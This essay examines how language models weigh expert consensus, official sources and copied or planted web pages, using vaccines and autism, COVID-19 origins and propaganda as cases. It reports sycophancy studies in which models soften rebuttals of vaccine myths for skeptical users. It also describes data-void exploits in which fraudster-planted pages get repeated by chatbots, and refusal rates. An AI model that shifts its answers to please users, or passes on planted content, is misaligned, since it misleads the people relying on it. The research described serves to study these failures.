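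Elizabeth Anderson (2011) considers what a layperson can check without judging the science. A language model is often in the same position. She suggests checking experts' qualifications, whether they have concealed conflicts of interest or misrepresented evidence, and whether they answer their critics or just repeat claims that others have refuted. After these checks, she asks whether the qualified and honest experts agree.

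Peter Vickers, who led the surveys of astrobiologists, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, provided that they form a large, international and diverse community. The astrobiologists' 86.6% agreement that extraterrestrial life is likely would fall short. The rejection of continental drift, the best-known mistaken consensus in geology, would probably fall short too, because geologists outside the United States took the idea more seriously than most American ones did. But the test requires a survey, and nobody has conducted one for most claims.

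### The studies of vaccines and autism

The fear that vaccines cause autism goes back mainly to a paper that Andrew Wakefield, then a British doctor, published in *The Lancet* in 1998. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, the paper described 12 children and stated that the parents of eight linked their child's autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that the children had been highly selected and that Wakefield had received money from a lawyer who was suing vaccine manufacturers. Ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew the claim in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

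Researchers have since tested the idea in far more children. *Vaccines are not associated with autism* (Taylor, Swerdfeger and Eslick, 2014) pooled ten earlier studies. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid and colleagues, 2019) followed children through Denmark's national registers. In 2025, Andersson and colleagues used similar registers to study aluminum, which many vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response (Statens Serum Institut, *Large Danish Study*). In 2026, a University of Washington team reported on US health records (Technology Networks, *No Link Between MMR Vaccine and Autism, Study Finds*).

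| Researchers | Children | What they compared | Result for autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 1,256,407 in five cohort studies, 9,920 in five case-control studies | Vaccination and later autism | No relationship in the cohort studies |
| Hviid and colleagues | 657,461, born in Denmark 1999–2010 | MMR vaccine or none | Hazard ratio 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Andersson and colleagues | More than 1 million, born in Denmark 1997–2018 | Amount of aluminum received from vaccines | No association |
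| University of Washington | More than 2.5 million in the US | First MMR dose between 11.5 and 24 months, or not | No association |

A hazard ratio compares how fast diagnoses occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. Hviid and colleagues followed children for an average of 7.6 years, and 6,517 of them, or about 1%, were diagnosed with autism. If the true ratio were 1.02, the top of the interval, vaccination would raise the rate by 2%, or about one extra diagnosis per 5,000 children. The best estimate is that it doesn't raise the rate at all. The team also found no increase among children who had an autistic sibling or other risk factors, which is evidence against the idea that the vaccine harms a susceptible minority.

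All of these studies are observational, so they could be biased in ways their confidence intervals don't reflect. Dolan (2026) points out in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* that a family's healthcare habits and early worries about a child's development can affect both vaccination and diagnosis. Parents who notice early signs of autism may put off the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. Families who see doctors often are more likely to get both the vaccine and a diagnosis, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The evidence is stronger because researchers have found the same result in countries with different health systems.

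Most of the evidence concerns MMR, so it is less direct for other vaccines. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and a federal review in 2021 found no new studies that changed this conclusion. "Inadequate" meant that researchers had done few suitable studies, not that experts were divided or that a link was likely. The Danish aluminum study has since supplied some of the missing evidence, because several vaccines given in infancy contain aluminum, but it compared larger and smaller amounts of aluminum rather than testing each vaccine separately.

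### What the CDC changed

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It changed the page on 19 November 2025, as The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the earlier statement "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link for infant vaccines. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines.

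The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. It explained in a note that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who, KFF Health News reports, had cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation. A model that retrieves this page could quote the CDC in support of either answer.

Scientific and medical bodies objected at once. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, as saying that independent researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people since 1998, and that the conclusion was unambiguous. National autism and disability organizations called the new wording false in a joint statement, AUCD's *Leading Autism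 and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025).

In July 2026 the CDC changed the page again, to win Cassidy's support for Erica Schwartz, the nominee for director. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the agency replaced only the note about the agreement, with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy backed Schwartz but said the page was still wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, said scientists know a great deal about the causes, which are primarily genetic.

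On 10 August President Trump issued an executive order to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines. The order doesn't mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research program had by then missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

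#### The CDC's reasons

The CDC is right that no study has ruled out every possible effect, but no study of any size could, because a study can only limit how large an effect might be. By the same standard, doctors couldn't say of any common food or medicine that it doesn't cause autism. The CDC changes the standard of proof that scientists normally share, which is Miller's third condition, and then reports that the claim fails the new one.

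The gap in the evidence for some infant vaccines is real, and the old wording did not mention it. However, on the new page, CDC uses this gap to cast doubt on vaccines in general. CDC acknowledges that the official reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between MMR and autism, but argues that the studies behind those reviews have serious flaws and that results from Denmark may not apply to the United States because the two countries have different vaccination schedules. The University of Washington study, which came out after the change, was of American children.

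The page's positive evidence is weak. One item is that the numbers of vaccines and autism diagnoses have both risen since the 1980s, but so have many other things. Another comes from the supplement to the Danish aluminum study, which showed a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminum among children born from 2007 to 2018. Andersson and colleagues examined 50 conditions. Even if aluminum affected none of them, 50 independent comparisons would produce between two and three "significant" results on average, and dividing the children by year of birth creates more chances for a false positive.

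A third item is a 2010 study that found a threefold risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination. Its publisher retracted it in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws. The CDC was still citing the study when it revised the page two months later, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. By Anderson's tests, this counts heavily against the source.

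### When the official record and the experts part ways

For decades, a model could have treated the CDC's official page on vaccines and autism as a good summary of expert opinion. In November 2025 the CDC changed the page, though expert opinion had not changed. A model that ranks websites by publisher would then have reversed its answer without any new study to justify it.

The model should follow the experts here, and treat the page as evidence of the CDC's position. Agencies often change their advice for good reasons, though, and a model trained before the change might wrongly dismiss it. So the model should check what evidence came with the change. If new studies had found an effect and researchers outside the agency had accepted them, the model would need to revise its answer. But the CDC reinterpreted old studies, and autism researchers rejected the reinterpretation.

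Abstaining may look like a neutral compromise, but the threshold rule set out earlier assumed that abstaining costs nothing. If a parent who gets no answer may skip the vaccine, silence has a cost of its own. Call that cost C. A flat answer is then worth giving when

p > (L − C)/(1 + L),

where p is the credence in the answer and L is the loss from a mistake. With L = 9 and C = 0 the threshold is 0.9, but with C = 2 it falls to 0.7. The cost isn't hypothetical. Technology Networks reports that the US had 2,371 measles cases in 2026 by the time the University of Washington study came out, more than in any year since 1991, and that 93% were in unvaccinated people.

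A good answer is therefore something like: "No. Large studies in several countries have found no link. The evidence is most direct for the MMR vaccine, and there are fewer studies of some other infant vaccines. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has disputed this, but medical organizations and autism researchers reject the change." This answer is definite, and its last sentence will help users who have seen the CDC page and wonder why the model contradicts it.

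A survey of the kind Vickers wants would make the case for this answer even stronger. Statements from medical organizations and a coalition of 300 researchers show that many experts agree, but not what share of all experts do.

### How a laboratory origin became a conspiracy theory and then a hypothesis

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, a Chinese city that had markets selling live wild animals and a leading center for research on bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The virus could have reached people from an infected animal or through a research accident.

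In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". A month later, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that features of the virus's genome showed nobody had deliberately constructed it. They added that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible.

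The phrase "conspiracy theory" covered claims of very different merit. Some people thought that China had built the virus as a weapon, others that researchers had engineered it for study, and others that a researcher had caught a natural virus while collecting or growing it. The virus's genome can be good evidence against the first two claims, but it is much weaker evidence against the third, because a natural virus that escaped from a lab would not show signs of engineering.

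Readers of the *Lancet* statement also lacked some relevant information. Peter Daszak, who organized it, led EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had funded work at the Wuhan institute, but the signatories declared no competing interests. The journal published a fuller disclosure from Daszak only in June 2021. In 2023 a US House committee released messages showing that Andersen and some of his co-authors had privately taken the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously in early February 2020. Andersen says further evidence changed their minds. That would be normal in science, but their paper gave readers little idea of how recently they had been in doubt.

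In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and natural spillover both remained viable explanations. President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to report within 90 days, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. Nobody had found proof of an accident, but people had noticed that the case against one was weaker than the statements of 2020 implied.

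### Where the question stands

Some of the evidence since then favors a natural origin. Michael Worobey, who had signed the letter in *Science*, reported with colleagues in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around Wuhan's Huanan market, even those with no known link to it. In 2024 another team reported that samples from the market contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and China has not released much of the early data.

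The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published a survey of experts in February 2024. On average, the 168 respondents, who included virologists and epidemiologists from 47 countries, put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. About a fifth thought an accident was the more likely origin. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent their fields exactly, but their answers fall far short of Vickers's 95%. At a credence of 0.77, the threshold rule supports saying "it was natural" without qualification only if L is below about 3.3.

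Intelligence agencies are more evenly split. The US agencies reported their conclusions in a 2021 review, and some have since changed them. Two German newspapers revealed in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had reached its own conclusion in 2020.

| Body | Date of judgment | Origin judged more likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | 2021 | Natural | Low |
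| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related | Low |
| BND | 2020 | Laboratory | 80–95% probability |

In the last column, only the German figure is a probability. The US agencies' confidence levels rate their evidence, and "low confidence" means that the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful quality. The CIA judged its favored origin more likely than not, on thin evidence, and added that both origins remained plausible. The Associated Press reported that the judgment was not based on new intelligence. A model should not count the agencies as independent sources, because they share much of their information.

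The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But the group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information the group had requested, including details of biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories and hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. One member resigned before publication, and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report.

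The question is therefore open in two of the senses distinguished at the start, because experts disagree and evidence that could settle it is missing. The records that China has withheld may help more than further argument about the existing data.

### False balance and closing a question too early

False balance means presenting two unequal sides as equal. A news report can do this without stating anything false. If it accurately quotes one scientist who thinks vaccines cause autism and one who doesn't, readers may think scientists are evenly divided. In an experiment published in 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found that people who read a "balanced" article about vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause it, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than people who read only that there was no link. Wikipedia's editors have a rule against giving a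 fringe claim, one held by a very small share of experts, as much weight as the mainstream view.

The opposite mistake is to treat a hypothesis as refuted before anyone has properly tested it. This mistake appears in the 2020 statements about the laboratory hypothesis. Users of a model trained on those statements would have read that scientists had debunked it.

The proposed tests separate the two cases fairly well.

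| Test | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | "COVID-19 did not come from a laboratory", as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied evidence | Registers and medical records from several countries, and research on the genetics of autism | Mainly the virus's genome, within weeks of its publication |
| Diverse experts | Independent teams in seven countries | Small groups of authors, some with close ties to the field under suspicion |
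| Freedom to dissent | Researchers repeatedly tested the dissenting claim, and a US government department now promotes it | Prominent scientists called dissent a conspiracy theory, and in early 2021 Facebook removed some of it |
| Shared standard of proof | Studies that limit the size of any effect | No agreed standard, and one label for several different claims |
| Measured agreement | Strong statements from medical bodies, which don't give a percentage | Not measured until later, and then well below 95% |

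A model could have run most of these checks in 2020 without knowledge of virology. It would have found no survey of scientists, no investigation of the laboratories and a narrow base of evidence. The right answer then was that most scientists who had commented thought a natural origin likely, but that nobody had yet thoroughly investigated the possibility of a laboratory accident.

The tests are less decisive than they look in the table. Freedom to dissent is hard to measure from outside, and supporters of the vaccine theory say that scientists have silenced them too. But researchers tested that theory in millions of children and published the results, which weakens the complaint. Researchers have had no comparable access to the laboratory records in Wuhan.

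"Both sides have a point" is also a risky default for the open question of COVID-19's origin. Suppose the survey's 77% is the right probability of a natural origin. A model that states 50% then adds (0.5 − 0.77)², or about 0.07, to its expected Brier score, while one that states 99% adds (0.99 − 0.77)², or about 0.05. Calling the two origins equally likely therefore scores slightly worse than near-certainty. But near-certainty also leads people to stop asking for the missing records, which the score doesn't measure.

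A good short answer about the origin of COVID-19 would be: "It isn't settled. In a survey published in 2024, experts gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average and a research accident 21%. Intelligence agencies are split, mostly with low confidence, and China has not released data that could help decide." A user who asks whether the virus was a biological weapon should get a firmer answer, because US agencies agree that it was not, even though they disagree about its origin.

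The CDC's website treats the well-tested claim that vaccines do not cause autism as open. The White House made the opposite mistake in April 2025, when it replaced the government's main COVID-19 information site with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, although the origin remains unresolved. A model that deferred to official sources would get both questions wrong, and always expressing more doubt, or always less, would also fail.

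### When the user doubts settled science

A model that correctly judges a question to be settled may still weaken its answer for a user who sounds doubtful. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether sycophancy leads models into false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

Cheon collected more than 100,000 responses from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others stated a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept the question the same but made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical, and mainly measured how often replies used wording that asserts the scientific consensus, hedges or presents two sides.

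None of the models retreated into false balance when faced with a single skeptical message about climate change. They responded in three ways.

- Llama insisted more. Its rate of consensus-asserting language nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly skeptical one. Cheon calls this reactive assertion.
- Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, which Cheon calls surface hedging. Its rate of consensus-asserting language rose by 0.054.
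- Mistral hardly changed at all. Its rate rose by 0.002, and Cheon calls this non-response.

Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so Cheon also had another model compare pairs of Llama's replies. That model rated the reply to the skeptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. The shift is real but much smaller than a tripling suggests.

Mistral looks like the steadiest of the three models. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral was steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. If so, its steadiness is accidental and may not last when the doubt is easier to detect.

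In conversations of five increasingly skeptical turns, Mistral's replies did change, but they became more assertive, so this is not evidence that it would give in. The claim about how Mistral's internal activity reflects the user's attitude is also less secure than it sounds. The published error margins correspond to only 50 test examples per model, and 72% is still better than chance, so the activity carried some information about that attitude. Cheon also replaced part of Llama's internal activity with activity from a neutral conversation. This restored the neutral behavior in half of the cases, but the result was not statistically significant, and Cheon doesn't treat it as proof of a cause.

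The results for the models that did notice are more worrying. With a strongly skeptical user, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly, by 0.133 on the same measure, but rebutted vaccine myths less firmly, by 0.050. Qwen showed no such reversal on vaccines. Over the five-turn conversations about climate, Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, but it fell by 0.38 points on established facts and rose by 0.50 on myths. A developer would have missed the weaker rebuttal of vaccine myths by testing only climate change, and the loss of firmness on established facts by testing only single messages. However, Cheon tested few items in the long conversations and doesn't know whether larger commercial models behave the same way.

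A user's doubt should not change a model's confidence about vaccines, because it is not evidence about them. By that standard, Mistral's unchanged answers to single messages were correct, whatever produced them, and Llama's greater insistence was an improvement only if it came with more reasons. The doubt does help show what the answer should explain. If a user is worried about aluminum, the answer should mention the Danish study of aluminum, and a model that doesn't detect the worry can't select that study in response.

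All of Cheon's questions have settled answers, so a model that asserted the majority view more strongly whenever someone challenged it would have scored well. In 2020, the same habit would have led it to dismiss a reasonable question about the Wuhan laboratories. A test that included the origin of COVID-19 alongside vaccines and evolution could show whether a model responds to the strength of the evidence or only to being challenged.

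## Topics on which only confident claims exist: copied sources and missing experts

Scientists have studied vaccines and the origin of COVID-19 at length, so a model can find out what experts think. On more obscure topics, everything a model finds may come from people who are sure of the answer, and many of them may be repeating one another.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru with slavish followers who believe whatever the guru believes, only because the guru believes it. If you ask ten of them a question, you will get the same answer ten times but learn only what the guru thinks. Similarly, hearing a rumor from a fourth person shouldn't make you more confident in it if all four are just repeating what they heard.

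### What a copy adds

Suppose you hear a claim first from X and then from Y. Together, they multiply the odds that it is true by

When sources X and Y both affirm a claim, their combined likelihood ratio is [P(X affirms | true) / P(X affirms | false)] × [P(Y affirms | true and X affirms) / P(Y affirms | false and X affirms)], where the second factor measures how much evidence Y adds once X's affirmation is known.

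The first ratio measures how strongly X's claim counts as evidence, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y affirms everything X affirms, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y doesn't repeat everything X says. If Y repeats 80% of X's true claims and 80% of X's false ones, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. To add anything, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Sources that are independent in this sense can still agree often, as two good eyewitnesses usually do because they both saw what happened.

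Now suppose the sources are only slightly better than a coin toss, each affirming a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. One affirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten independent affirmations multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but one affirmation and nine copies still multiply them only by 1.5. Ten independent affirmations would therefore raise a credence of 1% to about 37%, while one affirmation and nine copies would raise it to about 1.5%. A model that treated the copies as independent would assign the claim about 25 times the credence it should.

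Often nobody can tell how ten sources reached their opinions, so a model needs a default assumption. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat opinions as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even when neither has influenced the other. Goldman's assumption of shared sources is safer for web pages, because text is so easy to copy. A model can also look for signs of copying. If two pages misspell a name the same way or give the same wrong date, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

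### Followers who judge for themselves

Followers who use their own judgment can add weight to a view, and two philosophers have argued this against Goldman. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey goes further and rejects the general principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no weight.

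In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument with a story about cheating in a logic exam. You can see the answers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. Normally you should go with Beth and Chad, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. On Lackey's view, it matters how he decided to copy. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, her answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. If he would have copied anything, his answer adds no evidence. But Lackey thinks someone so uncritical is not Beth's peer, so you can discount Chad's answer without any principle about independence.

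Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give the example of two experts who separately read the same new book and find it convincing. Their beliefs share a source, but each expert has assessed the book, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

Goldman can accept most of this. His formula gives weight to anyone who is more likely to repeat a truth than a falsehood, and he describes a person who listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections X had missed, and finds answers to them. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such a person dependent. In practice, how much such followers add matters more, and light checking adds little. Suppose each of nine followers would repeat the guru's claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Each follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.125, and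 all nine together multiply them by about 2.9. This assumes that they checked separately. If all nine vetted the guru by reading the same flattering biography, they did roughly one check between them.

Sensible people can also repeat a claim without adding any evidence for it. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence. Suppose people judge a claim one after another, starting from even odds. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts. If the first two people affirm the claim, the odds in its favor are 2.25 to 1 before the third considers any private evidence. Contrary evidence would only reduce them to 1.5 to 1, so the third person affirms the claim regardless, and so does everyone after that. All the verdicts together therefore reflect only the first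 two people's evidence.

| What lies behind ten affirmations | Odds multiplied by | Credence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgments | 58 | 37% |
| One judgment and nine followers who check it lightly | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| A cascade in which two people used their own evidence | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| One judgment and nine copies | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, which is more than the figure in any row of the table. This is why Goldman thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the creationists.

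Barnett defends the principle that Lackey rejects, using a case in which nobody copies anybody. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. Dawn judges a certain chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An outsider should still think the chicken is about equally likely to be either, because all these judgments rest on only two methods. Everyone in the case is rational, so we can't dismiss the millions as bad thinkers.

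Barnett concludes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if knowing the second would let you predict the first with certainty. A model can apply this rule even when it's unclear who copied whom. For example, it can assess whether a manufacturer's page about a product would have let it predict what is on a retailer's page. The rule also explains why eight matching answers from one model are much weaker evidence than matching answers from eight people.

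### Counting pages instead of people

Suppose two of the 100 experts in a field believe a fringe claim. Those two write 50 articles each supporting it, and the other 98 write one article each against it. Just over half of the articles (100 of 198) then support a claim that only 2% of the experts believe. Someone who counted articles would conclude that the field was evenly divided.

If half of the other experts never write about the claim, the supporters' share of the text rises to 67%. If none of them write about it, the share is 100%. Such silence is plausible because, as with the papers on superconductors, experts who don't support a claim may see no reason to write about it. The more obscure the claim, the less likely it is that anyone has refuted it.

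Propagandists can produce far more text than two eager experts. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. If one organization decides what all of these sites claim, then by Goldman's formula a thousand of their articles repeating a claim support it no more than one does.

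Counting authors instead of articles corrects the first example by giving two supporters against 98 opponents. But if the 98 have written nothing, the count is two supporters and no opponents. No weighting of the existing text can recover the opinions of experts who never wrote about the topic.

### Data voids

A data void is a search topic on which little or no reliable text exists. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019. Voids often appear after sudden news. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information. A void can also depend on the search terms. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned quite different pages about the same scandal.

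Lawfare gives an example from the war in Ukraine. After Russia attacked the city of Kryvyi Rih one January, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. No such pilot existed, so nobody had reason to write about Jepp Hansen before the story appeared, and anyone who searched for the name early on would have found mostly the story.

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, looked for data voids among 1.4 million searches that social media users had shared, often while urging others to try them. They classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality voids. Google showed a banner warning that results might be unreliable on only 0.021% of the searches in October 2023 and on none in September 2024. The average quality of the results hardly changed between those dates, so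 Google may have dropped the banner.

A page of search results lets readers see what kinds of sources they are getting. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa, which exists only on a few pages written by a fraudster, is safe for a child. On a search engine, the parent would see a short, odd list of blogs and fringe forums, with no hospital or medical journal among them. A language model turns the same pages into a fluent paragraph with a few citations, which looks much like its answer about a well-studied drug such as aspirin.

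A parent who opens the citations can still notice the problem, but citations are an imperfect guide to where an answer came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in them.

### What models did with planted pages

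Guerra and colleagues measured how often models repeat material from a void. They created 56 voids in five subject areas and published one page of their own on each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a skeptical, excited or neutral tone.

The planted page appeared in the answers in 31% of conditions. The answer included both the page's content and a link to it in 28.6%, the content alone in 1.0%, and the link alone in 1.4%. Only 26.8% of the content that models cited or used came with a warning. At these rates, about 296 of every 1,000 answers would pass on planted content, about 217 of them without a warning.

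Asking skeptically helped only slightly, so users can't rely on it for protection. Guerra and colleagues found no evidence that the user's tone or choice of model made a large difference, such as halving the odds, but their sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

Every question was about a void and contained the words that led to it, so the 31% is not the rate at which models mislead people in general. The other 69% doesn't measure good judgment either, since a model can't cite a page that its search never returned. And an answer can cite a page without endorsing everything on it.

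Still, a rough calculation shows how the problem can be rare overall but serious where it occurs. Suppose 1% of questions fall into a void, near the top of the range that Robertson and colleagues found, and models pass on bad content without a warning in 22% of those cases. About one answer in 450 would then be affected. Most users would seldom see one, but a parent asking about Ulvexa would have a 22% chance of getting one.

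### Why other tests found fewer errors

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. It blamed the quantity of the network's articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and had treated chatbots that flagged a claim as disinformation the same as those that repeated it.

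For their own test, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four replies used a Pravda link to support disinformation.

The main evidence about why chatbots cite Pravda sites is which questions led to those sites. Three of the 13 questions were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the rest were about narrow ones. If the 34 Pravda links had been spread evenly across the questions, the three broad questions would have produced about eight. They produced none. NewsGuard's narrow questions produced 14, and narrow questions that the researchers had written to match Pravda stories produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they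 can find nothing better, not because the network has manipulated them by publishing so much.

This is good evidence that mass publication doesn't drown out reliable coverage where such coverage exists. But mass publication and voids are compatible explanations, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will cover many subjects that no newspaper covers, and will often be the only source in a void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids deliberately. Their sample of 416 replies is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the replies answer only 13 questions and so aren't all independent.

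More recent chatbots did well in a test that NPR, the US public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published in August. The two organisations chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

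The chatbots debunked the propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, they failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%), compared with 18 of 120 cases (15%) for the search engines. Most of the other chatbot replies mixed accurate analysis with misleading statements. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

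The comparison favored search engines by passing a results page if at least one relevant link did not repeat the story uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for some of the gap. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, but this is equally true of the questions its chatbot handled well.

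NPR's results are consistent with those of Guerra and colleagues because the two tests differed in how much reliable text was available. The shelling of a famous monastery gets plenty of news coverage, while Guerra and colleagues chose topics that had almost none. Other research suggests that this difference in coverage is what matters. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most sources cited by chatbots are credible and that chatbots rely heavily on fact-checking sites. Those sites help only if a fact-checker has written about the claim.

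Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested this more directly in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. They collected 2,268 replies from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories. The models rejected the story in 81% of replies, repeated it in 3% and left the user unable to tell whether it was true in 16%. The rejection rate was 93% for stories that at least one certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% for the others.

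Some of that gap may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are spreading widely, which newspapers are also more likely to cover. The researchers also found that models echoed the wording of published corrections available during training, which suggests that the corrections themselves helped. But corrections don't always work. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity wrote about the claims.

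How researchers choose their questions also affects the results. Euronews (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos in which models including Gemini cited an outlet under EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Demos took its 50 stories from ten of that outlet's articles, and questions drawn from one outlet's articles are especially likely to lead back to them.

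The language of a question also affects how often AI tools repeat false claims. NewsGuard tested 11 tools on ten false claims that favored China, and the tools repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems that the tools rely on in each language. Searching in more than one language can therefore help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that the only page debunking one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and summarized it in English.

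### Whether to refuse

Chatbots can avoid repeating false claims by refusing to answer, and they used to refuse much more often. According to NewsGuard figures in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

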